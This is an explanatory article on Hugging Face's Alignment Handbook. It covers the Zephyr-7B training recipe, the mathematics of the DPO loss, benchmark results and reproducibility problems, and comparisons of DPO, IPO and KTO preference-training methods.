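# Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook and open recipes for reproducing alignment methods

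## What is the Alignment Handbook, and what does it contain?

The Alignment Handbook is a public code repository from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models and datasets. Created in 2023, it contains scripts and settings for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Its best-known recipe reproduces Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model that Hugging Face's researchers trained in autumn 2023.

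"Alignment" has a narrow meaning here. In *Zephyr*, the paper accompanying the repository, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) use it to mean that a model responds to what its user intended. They write that they did not consider safety, such as whether the model produces harmful output or gives illegal advice. The handbook is therefore a manual for making chatbots helpful, which readers who know the term from the literature on catastrophic risk may not expect.

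### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers fix this in several stages, together called post-training. Lambert (2025), one of the handbook's original authors, covers these stages in their usual order in a textbook on the subject.

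Developers start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. Next they gather preference data, in which each prompt has two answers and a person has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. They then train a second network, the reward model, on these pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for the kind of answer people tend to choose.

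The next step is reinforcement learning, traditionally with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. According to Towards Data Science, the assistant answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO gradually adjusts the assistant's weights to favor answers that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Few people outside the large companies could repeat this in 2023, because it was expensive and technically complex. Tunstall and colleagues write that human feedback often comes "at enormous cost", and cite the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 as an example. A PPO run also has to coordinate the model in training, a frozen reference copy of it, the reward model and a steady supply of newly generated answers. In 2024, Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a new batch of PPO-trained open models were the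 first decent ones in quite a while, perhaps since StableVicuna in April 2023.

Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model, in 2023. For each pair of answers in the preference data, the training program computes how probable the chosen and rejected answers are under the model being trained and under a frozen copy of the SFT model. It then adjusts the weights to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the frozen copy. A setting called beta controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Because the dataset already contains both answers, the model doesn't have to generate text during training. This removes the most awkward part of the PPO loop and made preference training practical for a small team with a few hours on rented hardware.

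### How the handbook began

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the creation of the repository to 25 August 2023. The first packaged version credits six people: Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching, Nathan Lambert, Nazneen Rajani, Alexander "Sasha" Rush and Thomas Wolf. All six were also among the fourteen co-authors of the Zephyr paper, which the company's H4 team ("Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy") published on 25 October. The paper's abstract links to the repository for code, models, data and tutorials. The README, the front page of the repository, gives 10 November as the release date of the full training code, about two weeks after the paper.

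In the first README of *The Alignment Handbook*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) explain why they thought the project was worth doing. ChatGPT and the Llama models had led to many open chatbots, but most of that work stopped at supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Meta's Llama 2 paper had shown that training on human preferences after SFT significantly improved helpfulness and safety. Yet there were "few public resources" on how to train such models, what data to collect and which metrics to watch. The handbook was meant to fill that gap with recipes that "span the whole pipeline".

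The handbook's promise to cover the whole pipeline is ambitious, and it is fair to judge the contents against it. The problem it addresses was real and has outlasted the handbook's busiest period. In *AlignTune*, Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) still describe post-training work as scattered across separate tools and improvised connecting code, which makes experiments hard to reproduce.

### What a recipe consists of

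A recipe in the handbook is an ordinary training run with its choices written down. The Zephyr page, *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, shows how the parts fit. The user types one command for each stage, and the command joins three files:

- a script, such as `run_sft.py` or `run_dpo.py`, which carries out one kind of training;
- a settings file in YAML, a plain-text format, which names the starting model and the datasets and fixes values such as the learning rate;
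- a hardware configuration, which tells Accelerate, Hugging Face's launcher, how to spread the work over the available processors.

Training Zephyr takes two such commands, one for SFT and one for DPO, which starts from the model that SFT produced. Each stage has two versions of its settings file. The full version trains every weight and requires eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, using DeepSpeed ZeRO-3 to divide the model and its training state among them. The other version uses QLoRA, which compresses the frozen model and trains only a small set of added weights, and its commands launch a single process. A university group without a cluster could plausibly run the QLoRA version but not the full one.

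The datasets are public and hosted on Hugging Face's site. The user lists them by name in a YAML settings file, with the fraction of each to include. Hugging Face's code from late 2024 then mixes and shuffles them with a fixed random seed, so two people with the same file get the same examples in the same order. The user can also override any value in the file from the command line, which is convenient for experiments but means that the file alone is not proof of what somebody ran.

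The handbook is weaker on software versions. According to the installation notes, the precise version of PyTorch, the machine-learning framework, matters for reproducibility, but the version they specify changed from 2.1.0 in November 2023 to 2.6.0 by August 2025. A newcomer who follows the current instructions therefore runs the 2023 recipe on rather different software from the original.

### TRL, and what the handbook adds to it

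Most of the training code the handbook uses comes from TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training, which is several years older. TRL supplies "trainers", components that each implement one method, such as SFT or DPO. The user gives a trainer a model and a dataset, and it runs the optimization. The handbook's settings classes for SFT and DPO extend TRL's with a few extra fields and changed defaults. The handbook also adds code for mixing datasets, putting conversations into the format the model expects, and removing training examples that overlap with HumanEval, a coding test.

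The handbook contributes more through its choices of training settings and data than through its software. TRL will run DPO with any learning rate and preference data the user supplies, including combinations that ruin the model. A recipe records one combination that worked, names the data, and has a published model to compare against.

TRL has since grown much larger than the handbook. According to Hugging Face's post *TRL v1.0* (31 March 2026), the library has more than 75 post-training methods and 3 million downloads a month. Other widely used tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, build on TRL, and its developers acknowledge that renaming an argument could break those tools at once. Version 1.0 therefore separates a stable core, which includes SFT, DPO and reward modelling, from an experimental part with no guarantee of stability. ORPO, which one of the handbook's four training scripts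 uses, is in the experimental part.

TRL now also offers some of the convenience that the handbook originally provided. According to Hugging Face's *TRL* project page, a user can start an SFT or DPO run with one short command and no script. The command comes with no guidance on which beta value to choose.

### The releases

Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook*, in its README of about August 2025, gives nine dated releases:

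- **10 November 2023:** the training code for Zephyr-7B-β, together with No Robots, a dataset of human-written instructions and answers.
- **18 January 2024:** a set of evaluations comparing DPO with two rival preference methods, KTO and IPO.
- **1 February 2024:** a recipe for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises answers against written principles.
- **1 March 2024:** Zephyr 7B Gemma, which applies AI feedback to Google's Gemma 7B.
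- **12 March 2024:** StarChat2 15B, a recipe for coding assistants.
- **12 April 2024:** Zephyr 141B, a much larger model built on Mixtral 8x22B with ORPO, in collaboration with the data company Argilla and KAIST AI in South Korea.
- **18 August 2024:** SmolLM-Instruct v0.2, for very small models.
- **21 November 2024:** SmolLM2-Instruct, its successor.
- **24 July 2025:** the full post-training recipe for SmolLM3-3B, a small model that can answer either directly or after a written chain of reasoning.

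Five of the nine releases date from January to April 2024. The next fifteen months brought only three, all for Hugging Face's own SmolLM family. The last of these, for SmolLM3, is still substantial. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes extra training on reasoning text, then SFT, then a variant of DPO, and promises the data mixture and scripts. The handbook's recipe appeared sixteen days later.

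No Robots contains 10,000 examples written by paid human writers, with 9,500 for training and 500 for testing. It is modeled on the instruction data used for InstructGPT. Zephyr and most other open chatbots of 2023 learned instead from text that other models had generated. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots*, 4,560 of the examples are requests to generate text, 1,240 are open questions, 1,120 are brainstorming, and only 350 involve code. Most are single exchanges.

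The team also warns in the card that two popular tests of chat models, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, use models such as GPT-4 as judges, and that these judges tend to favour models trained on GPT output. A model trained on No Robots may score lower for that reason alone, so the team recommends human evaluation as well. The card's sections on who the annotators were and how they worked contain only a placeholder. The dataset's licence forbids commercial use, while the handbook's code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

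### What the team promised and what it delivered

The first README listed four techniques for the initial release. Later versions expanded the list to six, and nearly two years after the code came out, the README still used the wording that the initial release "will focus on" them. The scripts only partly match the list.

| Technique | Announced in 2023 | Training script by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
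| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Reward modelling | Yes | No |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | No |
| DPO | Yes | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Added later | Yes |
| ORPO | Added later | Yes |
| PPO | No | No |

The handbook also covers continued pretraining, which is further training on raw text before any of the chat stages, for instance to adapt a model to a new language. Its example is a small GPT-2 recipe for Dutch. Another addition is ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in a single stage.

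The handbook lacks recipes for both rejection sampling and reward modelling, which are closely linked. In rejection sampling, developers have the model generate several answers to each prompt, keep the best, and fine-tune on those. A reward model usually picks the best answers, so a rejection-sampling recipe would be of little use without one for reward modelling. Reward modelling seems to have been planned, since the handbook's data code from late 2024 can format examples for a reward model, but the package has no settings class to train one.

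The handbook never shipped a recipe for PPO, at least through the last release on its list, so the "whole pipeline" it covers is the DPO pipeline. The team never promised a PPO recipe, and the list of techniques mentions PPO only when it calls DPO "a powerful and promising alternative" to it. TRL does include PPO and a reward-model trainer, so a determined user can assemble classic RLHF from parts, but would have to find the workable settings that a recipe would normally provide. The team has not explained the gap, but most likely DPO made the older stages look unnecessary to people working with open models.

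In November 2023 Hugging Face said it was working on a series of guides explaining methods like DPO, with lessons from collecting human preferences in practice. The README's project map listed a "chapters" folder for educational content. The folder was still listed in May 2025 but had been removed by August, though the sentence about the coming guides remained.

Hugging Face published teaching material outside the Alignment Handbook. Some recipes have a companion blog post. *a smol course* is a practical course on aligning small models that runs on most local machines, and it has more GitHub stars (users' public bookmarks) than the handbook. *The Smol Training Playbook* has chapters on choosing a base model, building preference datasets and which settings matter. These are better starting points for a reader looking for the handbook that the 2023 README described.

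### Upkeep

The project has always relied on one person, Lewis Tunstall, who made 50 of the 103 commits (recorded changes to the code) in the index's count. Nobody else made more than six. Outsiders also contributed, and the count includes 29 people, many of whom made a single change.

Some user reports have waited a long time for an answer. In June 2024, the handbook's *Issues* page on GitHub still listed several as open, including one from February titled "Major bug", in which a user alleged that the SFT and DPO scripts did not apply the chat format. Another user could not find the released weights from the comparison of DPO, KTO and IPO, and a third could not access the published scores for the Constitutional AI models. These are complaints rather than findings, but they concern reproducibility, which is the handbook's purpose. The five models on Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook*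 page, which hosts the reference versions of the Zephyr runs, date from January 2024.

Interest in the repository has levelled off but not disappeared. It had 5,336 stars and 454 forks (copies that users make to modify) around August 2025. The tracking site Beam showed 488 forks in May 2026, and Beam's *Is huggingface/alignment-handbook still actively maintained?* (2026) lists 5,625 stars and 34 contributors for July. Beam labelled the project "dying" in the spring and "stalling" in the summer, but these labels come from an automatic score and deserve little weight. The dates of changes to the repository are more informative. The latest commit that Beam records is from 8 April 2026, but Beam doesn't indicate what it changed, so the last substantial addition on record is the SmolLM3 recipe of July 2025.

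## How does the Zephyr recipe work, and can it be repeated?

The Zephyr recipe turns a base model into a chatbot without human annotation. One OpenAI model generates dialogues for the base model to imitate, and another grades the answers used in preference training. Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size in 2023.

### The two datasets

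The SFT data comes from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team first trained on all of it, and the resulting model capitalised words incorrectly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the user only asked how to clean a car. Both problems came from the data, so the team corrected the capitalisation, which was wrong in about 5% of the dataset, and filtered out the unhelpful replies. They ended up with about 200,000 dialogues.

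The preference data comes from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, from a mix of models. GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instruction. For each prompt, the team marked the answer with the highest average score as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. They picked at random instead of always taking the worst answer because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder task, so in some pairs the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one.

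A single label also hides where the scores conflicted. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study of these labels, points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, the label has to favor one over the other.

### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as classic RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model. Here the reference is the frozen SFT model. As Lambert shows in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives

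$$r(x,y) = \beta\, d(x,y) + \beta \ln Z(x), \qquad \text{where } d(x,y) = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reward is therefore beta times the logarithm of a probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. (The Zephyr paper leaves out the logarithm in $d$ when it states the reward. This must be a misprint, because the logarithm is there in the paper's training objective.)

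The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into preferences. It makes the probability that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the loss to minimise is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(d(x,y_w) - d(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

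The symbols are:

- $x$, the prompt, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one;
- $d$, the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of DPO;
- $\pi$, the model in training, which takes the place of the best model;
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the frozen SFT model;
- $\beta$, the beta setting;
- $\sigma$, the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability;
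- $\mathbb{E}$, the average over all pairs in the dataset;
- $Z(x)$, in the reward formula, a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The lower beta is, the further the model must separate the chosen answer from the rejected one to reach a given loss. When training begins, the model and its frozen reference copy are identical, so $d$ is zero for both answers and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose the chosen answer then gains 5 nats (natural-log units) over the reference, which makes it about 148 times more probable, and the rejected answer loses 5. The gap between them is 10 nats. With beta at 0.1, the number inside the logistic function is 1 and the loss falls to 0.313. With beta at 0.01, that number is 0.1 and the loss falls only to 0.644. The gap would have to reach 100 nats to bring the loss down to 0.313 at the lower beta.

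Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that the gradient gives more weight to a pair the more wrong the model is about it. In the example, that weight starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.27 at beta 0.1, but only to 0.475 at beta 0.01. At the lower beta, the pair therefore keeps pushing the model away from the reference almost as hard as before.

The original Zephyr run used a beta of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5e-7, forty times lower than in the SFT stage. The learning rate was probably the more valuable discovery. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert describes it as low enough to confuse many practitioners and necessary for getting DPO to work on larger models.

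### What happens in a real run

In the example the chosen answer became more likely, but the loss doesn't require this. It depends only on the gap, which training can also widen by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

In Hugging Face's own reference run, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, the final reward on held-out data was -0.86 for chosen answers and -1.53 for rejected ones, according to the model card. A negative reward means that an answer is less probable than it was under the SFT model, so both kinds of answer became less probable. The chosen answer had the higher reward in 74% of pairs, so the training worked by DPO's own measure.

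Converting these rewards to nats requires the beta, which is missing from the card's list of settings but can be calculated from its training log. Between step 100 and the end of the run, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 90.6 nats while their reward fell by 0.906, so beta was 0.01. The rejected answers give the same figure. On average, the chosen answers therefore lost about 86 nats relative to the SFT model, and the rejected ones about 153. These are totals over every token in an answer, so a modest drop per token adds up. Under the SFT model, the two kinds of answer were about equally likely, at roughly -250 and -252 nats.

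The run that trained all the weights drifted further. At the last checkpoint in the log of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, the rewards were -1.09 for chosen responses and -2.11 for rejected ones. Beta was again 0.01, so the log-probabilities had fallen by about 109 and 211 nats.

Lambert calls falling rewards normal in DPO training. The lost probability goes to text that is in neither the chosen nor the rejected column of the dataset, and Lambert writes that the practical effect is not well known. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which proposes a rival method without a reference model, reports a related weakness. After DPO, the model gave the chosen answer a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. DPO had improved the ranking measured relative to the SFT model, but the ranking by the model's own probabilities is what matters when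 it writes an answer.

### The 2023 results

The paper's main result was that Zephyr could compete with Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama2-Chat-70B scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Zephyr won 90.6% of these comparisons and Llama2-Chat-70B won 92.7%, a difference within two standard deviations.

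Some larger open models did better on MT-Bench, including WizardLM-70B, which scored 7.71. GPT-4 scored 8.99. Zephyr was also much weaker than the proprietary models in maths and coding. Even an example that the team picked to show its arithmetic contains a mistake. In the example, a startup spends 8,000 dollars in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gives the total as 16,000, and the DPO model correctly gives 12,000. But when asked about a third year, the DPO model lists 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 and gives their sum as 12,000 instead of 14,000.

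To find out which stage produced the gains, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, running each stage for one epoch (one pass through the data).

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07% |

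DPO alone failed because the model never properly learned the chat format. After answering, it kept printing the markers that separate speakers. The most informative row is the one with two rounds of SFT. That model got worse after training on the best UltraFeedback answers, although the paper describes this step as having no impact. Good examples alone were not enough, so DPO probably helped by contrasting them with worse ones.

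The paper also overstates DPO's benefit by reporting a large increase on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the gain over SFT is 0.42 points, less than the standard error of about 1.2. The evidence for one epoch of DPO therefore comes from MT-Bench, for which the paper gives no error bars.

The final model had three epochs of DPO. After the first, it already ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, a classic sign of overfitting, yet further DPO lowered benchmark scores only when the SFT stage had lasted more than one epoch. In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that the number of epochs made a real difference, since MT-Bench differences of this size are often thought to be noise.

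### GPT-4 as the judge

Tunstall and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it uses GPT-4 as an evaluator. They say GPT-4 favors models trained on GPT outputs, a bias the No Robots card also warns of, and prefers long answers, even incorrect ones.

Using GPT-4 as a judge is a bigger problem for Zephyr than usual, because GPT-4 also graded the preference data. DPO trained the model to produce the kind of answers GPT-4 rated highly, and GPT-4 then scored the model's answers in the evaluation. Lambert calls this a possible form of contamination that is hard to measure. The comparison with Llama2-Chat-70B is the most vulnerable to it, because Meta trained that model on human preferences instead. Human evaluation might have resolved the question, but the paper reports none.

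Multiple-choice tests don't use the judge, and Zephyr scored highest on them among the 7B models the paper compared. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 61.4 against 55.4 for Mistral's own chat model. But the paper doesn't give multiple-choice scores for Zephyr's SFT stage, so these results can't show that DPO helped. The result on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, deserves little weight because UltraFeedback contains some of the test's questions, as Lambert also notes.

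### Corrections after the release

On 27 November 2023, about a month after the paper came out, the Argilla developer dvsrepo reported a bug in UltraFeedback in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023). Some answers that deserved the lowest score, 1 or less, had a 10 or another high score. In pairs built from those scores, DPO was training the model towards the worst answer. A colleague searched for top scores with negative written critiques and found about 1,800, or roughly 3% of the prompts. The count is approximate because the software used to detect negative critiques misread some.

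Hugging Face found a second fault, a learning-rate scheduler bug in its own library, TRL, that had ended SFT runs early. After accounting for both problems, the team changed the DPO settings from three epochs at beta 0.1 to one epoch at beta 0.01. *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* describes the performance as "comparable" to the original model's but gives no scores.

The team deserves credit for the correction, but because of it the current recipe does not recreate the original run. Zephyr-7B-β, the model people download, was trained on the faulty labels with the old settings. Rebuilding it exactly would require the old dataset, the old version of TRL and the hyperparameters from the paper.

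The effect of changing beta is also hard to isolate, because the data, the length of SFT and the number of DPO epochs changed with it. If such different settings really do score alike, either the recipe is not very sensitive to them or the benchmarks are too coarse to detect the differences. Hugging Face later tested beta more systematically.

### Software and hardware

Hugging Face's *alignment-handbook* (2023) tried to standardise the software as well as the settings. As it stood in 2024, its installation file required exact versions of PyTorch (2.1.2), TRL (0.7.10) and several other packages. A comment in the file told contributors to do this for any fast-moving dependency and gave Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, as the example. But the file accepted any version of Transformers from 4.38.2 upwards, with a note that this version fixed the computation of RoPE, the method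 by which the model keeps track of word order. Hugging Face had trained its QLoRA reference model with version 4.36.2, before that fix, so a user who followed the instructions would not have been running the same code.

The full recipe requires eight A100 GPUs, which is modest for a model of this size. The team used 16, and a typical experiment took two to four hours.

The QLoRA version can run on a single GPU, but it is a slightly different experiment. Hugging Face trained its QLoRA reference model on eight GPUs, with 64 pairs in each training step. With the same settings per GPU, one GPU would process only eight pairs per step, unless the user accumulated more before each update. The QLoRA version also used a learning rate of 5e-6, ten times the paper's rate.

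### Has anyone repeated it?

Reproducing Zephyr can mean running the code, matching the published scores, or confirming the claim that DPO on AI feedback makes a better chatbot than SFT alone.

The code runs outside Hugging Face. Autometa's *Mistral-7B-v0.1* (2024), a public training log, records a completed DPO run in March 2024 that took 32 minutes on eight A100s. The user used their own SFT weights and a personal copy of the handbook, so the settings may have differed from the official ones. A completed run is also not evidence of the model's quality.

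Matching the scores is harder, because they depend on the judge as well as the model. The best evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who followed the Zephyr pipeline to get a baseline for their own method. Their DPO model scored 7.3 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, nearly identical to the Zephyr paper's 7.34. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which they consider more accurate, the same model scored 5.9. They started from Hugging Face's published SFT model, so they repeated only the DPO stage. They also stress that every method they compared needed careful tuning.

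Other users have tested released models, without retraining them, and failed to match the published scores. In *Can't Reproduce MT Bench Results*, a user got 5.7 with the released weights of Zephyr 7B Gemma, a sister model, instead of the reported 7.81. Another user reported on GitHub in March 2024 that the handbook's Constitutional AI models fell short of their published MT-Bench scores. Either gap could come from the chat format or the judge version rather than the models.

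The claim about DPO has held up better than the individual scores. Meng and colleagues found that DPO raised the MT-Bench score with both judges, from 6.3 to 7.3 with GPT-4 and from 4.8 to 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo. It also raised the length-adjusted win rate from 8.4% to 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a much stronger opponent than the original AlpacaEval.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI copied Zephyr's DPO settings for Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model with a different base model, different SFT data and separate training code. Their first run succeeded, which is some evidence that the settings work at a larger scale. The test was not fully independent, since Lambert worked on both projects and both used UltraFeedback. GPT-4 models judged all of these chat tests, and neither project tested whether people would prefer Zephyr to Llama2-Chat-70B.

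## What have people tested with the recipes?

### DPO against IPO and KTO

Hugging Face's larger test of beta, which the handbook has included since January 2024, also compared three training losses, DPO, IPO and KTO. The team started from two models, the Zephyr SFT model and OpenHermes, another chat model built on Mistral 7B. They trained each model with each loss at ten values of beta (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), then compared all 60 runs on MT-Bench.

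All three losses depend on $d$, the change in an answer's log-probability since preference training began:

- **DPO** lowers the loss whenever the gap between the chosen answer's $d$ and the rejected answer's $d$ grows, with no upper limit.
- **IPO** (identity preference optimization) sets a target for that gap and penalises overshooting it as well as falling short.
- **KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) scores each answer separately as desirable or undesirable, so it can also use data that doesn't come in pairs.

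For a single pair, the IPO loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(d(x,y_w) - d(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The target gap is therefore 50 nats at a beta of 0.01, 5 nats at 0.1 and about half a nat at 0.9. For comparison, Hugging Face's reference DPO run with QLoRA ended with an average gap of about 67 nats.

According to Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), the DeepMind researchers who proposed IPO were worried about overfitting. If one answer always wins, DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing the losing answer's probability towards zero, and the pull towards the reference model becomes too weak to stop it. Zephyr's preference data has one pair per prompt and one label per pair, so one answer always wins, and there was a plausible case for using IPO. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, replied with a one-page note that defended DPO and suggested ways to strengthen the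 pull towards the reference model.

Argilla reports that IPO performed well with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes, and calls the evidence for IPO inconclusive.

A software fault also affected the IPO results. According to *DPO important fixes*, the release notes for TRL 0.7.11, the developers fixed issues with the IPO loss, "leading to consistent results" in their newest experiments. The notes don't describe the fault or give scores from before and after. In 2024 the handbook required the version just before the fix, so anyone who followed its instructions and chose IPO would have trained with the faulty loss. In March 2024 Argilla was still telling readers to install TRL's development version if they wanted to use IPO.

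The obvious way to check the comparison would be to re-score the trained models, but a user on Hugging Face's issue page could not find the weights.

### Independent comparisons

In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), Saeidi, Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University ran a similar comparison. They trained Hugging Face's published Zephyr SFT model on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, which drops the reference model and adds an SFT term to the loss. They conclude that KTO beat the other methods on everything except MMLU.

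The paper's tables put KTO and DPO closer together. On ARC, a test of science questions, KTO scored 57.8, behind both DPO (61.6) and the SFT model it started from (60.4). The paper also lists DPO's average on seven reasoning tests as 65.64, which would put it below SFT, but the seven scores average 68.29. The listed figure is probably a copying error, because it matches DPO's average on two question-answering tests. With the correct average, KTO's lead over DPO shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.5.

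| Training | Reasoning, average of seven tests | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.1 | 26.8 | 60.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 68.3 (recalculated) | 30.6 | 59.9 |
| SFT, then IPO | 67.2 | 31.3 | 59.9 |
| SFT, then CPO | 67.0 (recalculated) | 27.9 | 59.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 68.8 | 34.7 | 59.5 |

KTO's clearest win was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with definite answers, where it scored eight points higher than SFT. On MT-Bench, the results depend on the starting model. When Saeidi and colleagues started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, IPO scored 7.60, DPO and KTO both scored 7.51, and SFT scored 7.47. They name KTO the winner there too, although IPO scored higher.

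This study's main weakness is that it used the same beta, 0.1, for every method. Beta means something different in each loss, so a value that suits KTO may work poorly for IPO. The paper also doesn't give the TRL version, which matters for IPO because of the fault.

Saeidi and colleagues also found that every method scored best on MT-Bench with only 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 preference pairs. This may be because the longer runs changed the model too much, rather than because the methods need so little data. They used batches of eight pairs, so a full pass took roughly 7,900 updates, compared with about 1,000 at the 64 pairs per step used in Hugging Face's QLoRA reference run.

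They also tried skipping SFT. On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO then did worse than SFT alone, as the Zephyr team had found with DPO, while KTO and CPO did about as well as SFT alone. On GSM8K, both DPO and KTO scored higher without the SFT stage (36.0 against 30.6 for DPO, and 42.2 against 34.7 for KTO). SFT on UltraChat seems to improve a model's conversation but weaken its arithmetic somewhat.

### What careful tuning changes

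A larger study avoids the single-beta problem. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, including DPO and IPO but not KTO, using the two Zephyr datasets and three base models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3). For most methods they tried at least six values of beta and several learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

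After tuning, most differences between methods were small. On Arena-Hard, which uses a GPT model to judge answers to difficult prompts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.6% after SFT. DPO raised that to 19.0%, IPO to 19.1% and SimPO to 21.5%, and these three results have overlapping confidence intervals. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3B model, seven of the eight methods won 90% to 93% of comparisons.

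Two families of loss did perform differently. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so they depend only on the gap between the two answers. The other four are pointwise and push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3% on Arena-Hard, below every pairwise method, and the same split appeared on Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly. KTO also scores answers separately, so the result is a reason, though only by analogy, to doubt that KTO is generally better.

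These experiments also suggest that the betas in Hugging Face's 60 runs were too high. On Mistral 7B the best values were 0.005 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, and on Llama 3.1 8B they were 0.003 and 0.001. Hugging Face tried nothing below 0.01, and nine of its ten values were 0.1 or higher. The handbook later lowered Zephyr's beta from 0.1 to 0.01, which was therefore a change in the right direction but may have been too small.

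For IPO, Gorbatovski and colleagues sum log-probabilities over the whole answer; code that averages them per token would need a different beta. With beta at 0.001, their target gap is 500 nats, about five times the gap in Hugging Face's full DPO reference run. The limit that distinguishes IPO from DPO probably had little effect at that setting, which would help explain why the two methods scored alike.

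A low beta isn't always best. When the same researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on maths problems, DPO worked best at 0.1. It raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 22% after SFT to 30%, and IPO did equally well. These tests didn't use a GPT judge, so they are some of the better evidence that preference training can improve more than a model's style.

The study also tested ORPO, the handbook's single-stage method, on Llama 3.1 8B. One-stage ORPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running a separate SFT stage first, then training with only the preference part of ORPO's loss, raised the win rate to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

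The second concerns the amount of SFT data. Models trained on only 5–10% of the UltraChat dialogues, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000, reached at least 95% of the final score that models trained on the full set reached. A small team could therefore save most of the cost of the SFT stage, at least if it cares mainly about chat benchmarks.

The SmolLM3 recipe of 2025 uses anchored preference optimization (APO) in place of ordinary DPO. The study included one version, APO-Zero, among its pointwise methods. APO-Zero's loss rewards the model for making chosen answers more probable than they were at the start, which DPO's loss doesn't require. APO-Zero trailed the pairwise methods on the 7B and 8B models. But the study found no clear difference between pointwise and pairwise methods at three billion parameters, the size of SmolLM3, so it isn't strong evidence against Hugging Face's choice.

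### Constitutional AI with a small open model

The Zephyr team had set safety aside, and the handbook's Constitutional AI recipe was an attempt to add it. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) explains the procedure, which adapts Anthropic's method to a 7B model:

1. The model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, such as how to steal a phone from a shop.
2. A follow-up prompt asks it to criticise its answer under a written principle, for instance whether the answer is suitable for young children.
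3. Another prompt asks it to rewrite the answer to fix the problem.

The team generated these exchanges with Mistral 7B Instruct, which is helpful but has few safeguards. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset and the principles from Anthropic's example constitution. The team also had to show the small model worked examples, because with the principles alone it tended to open its revisions with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response".

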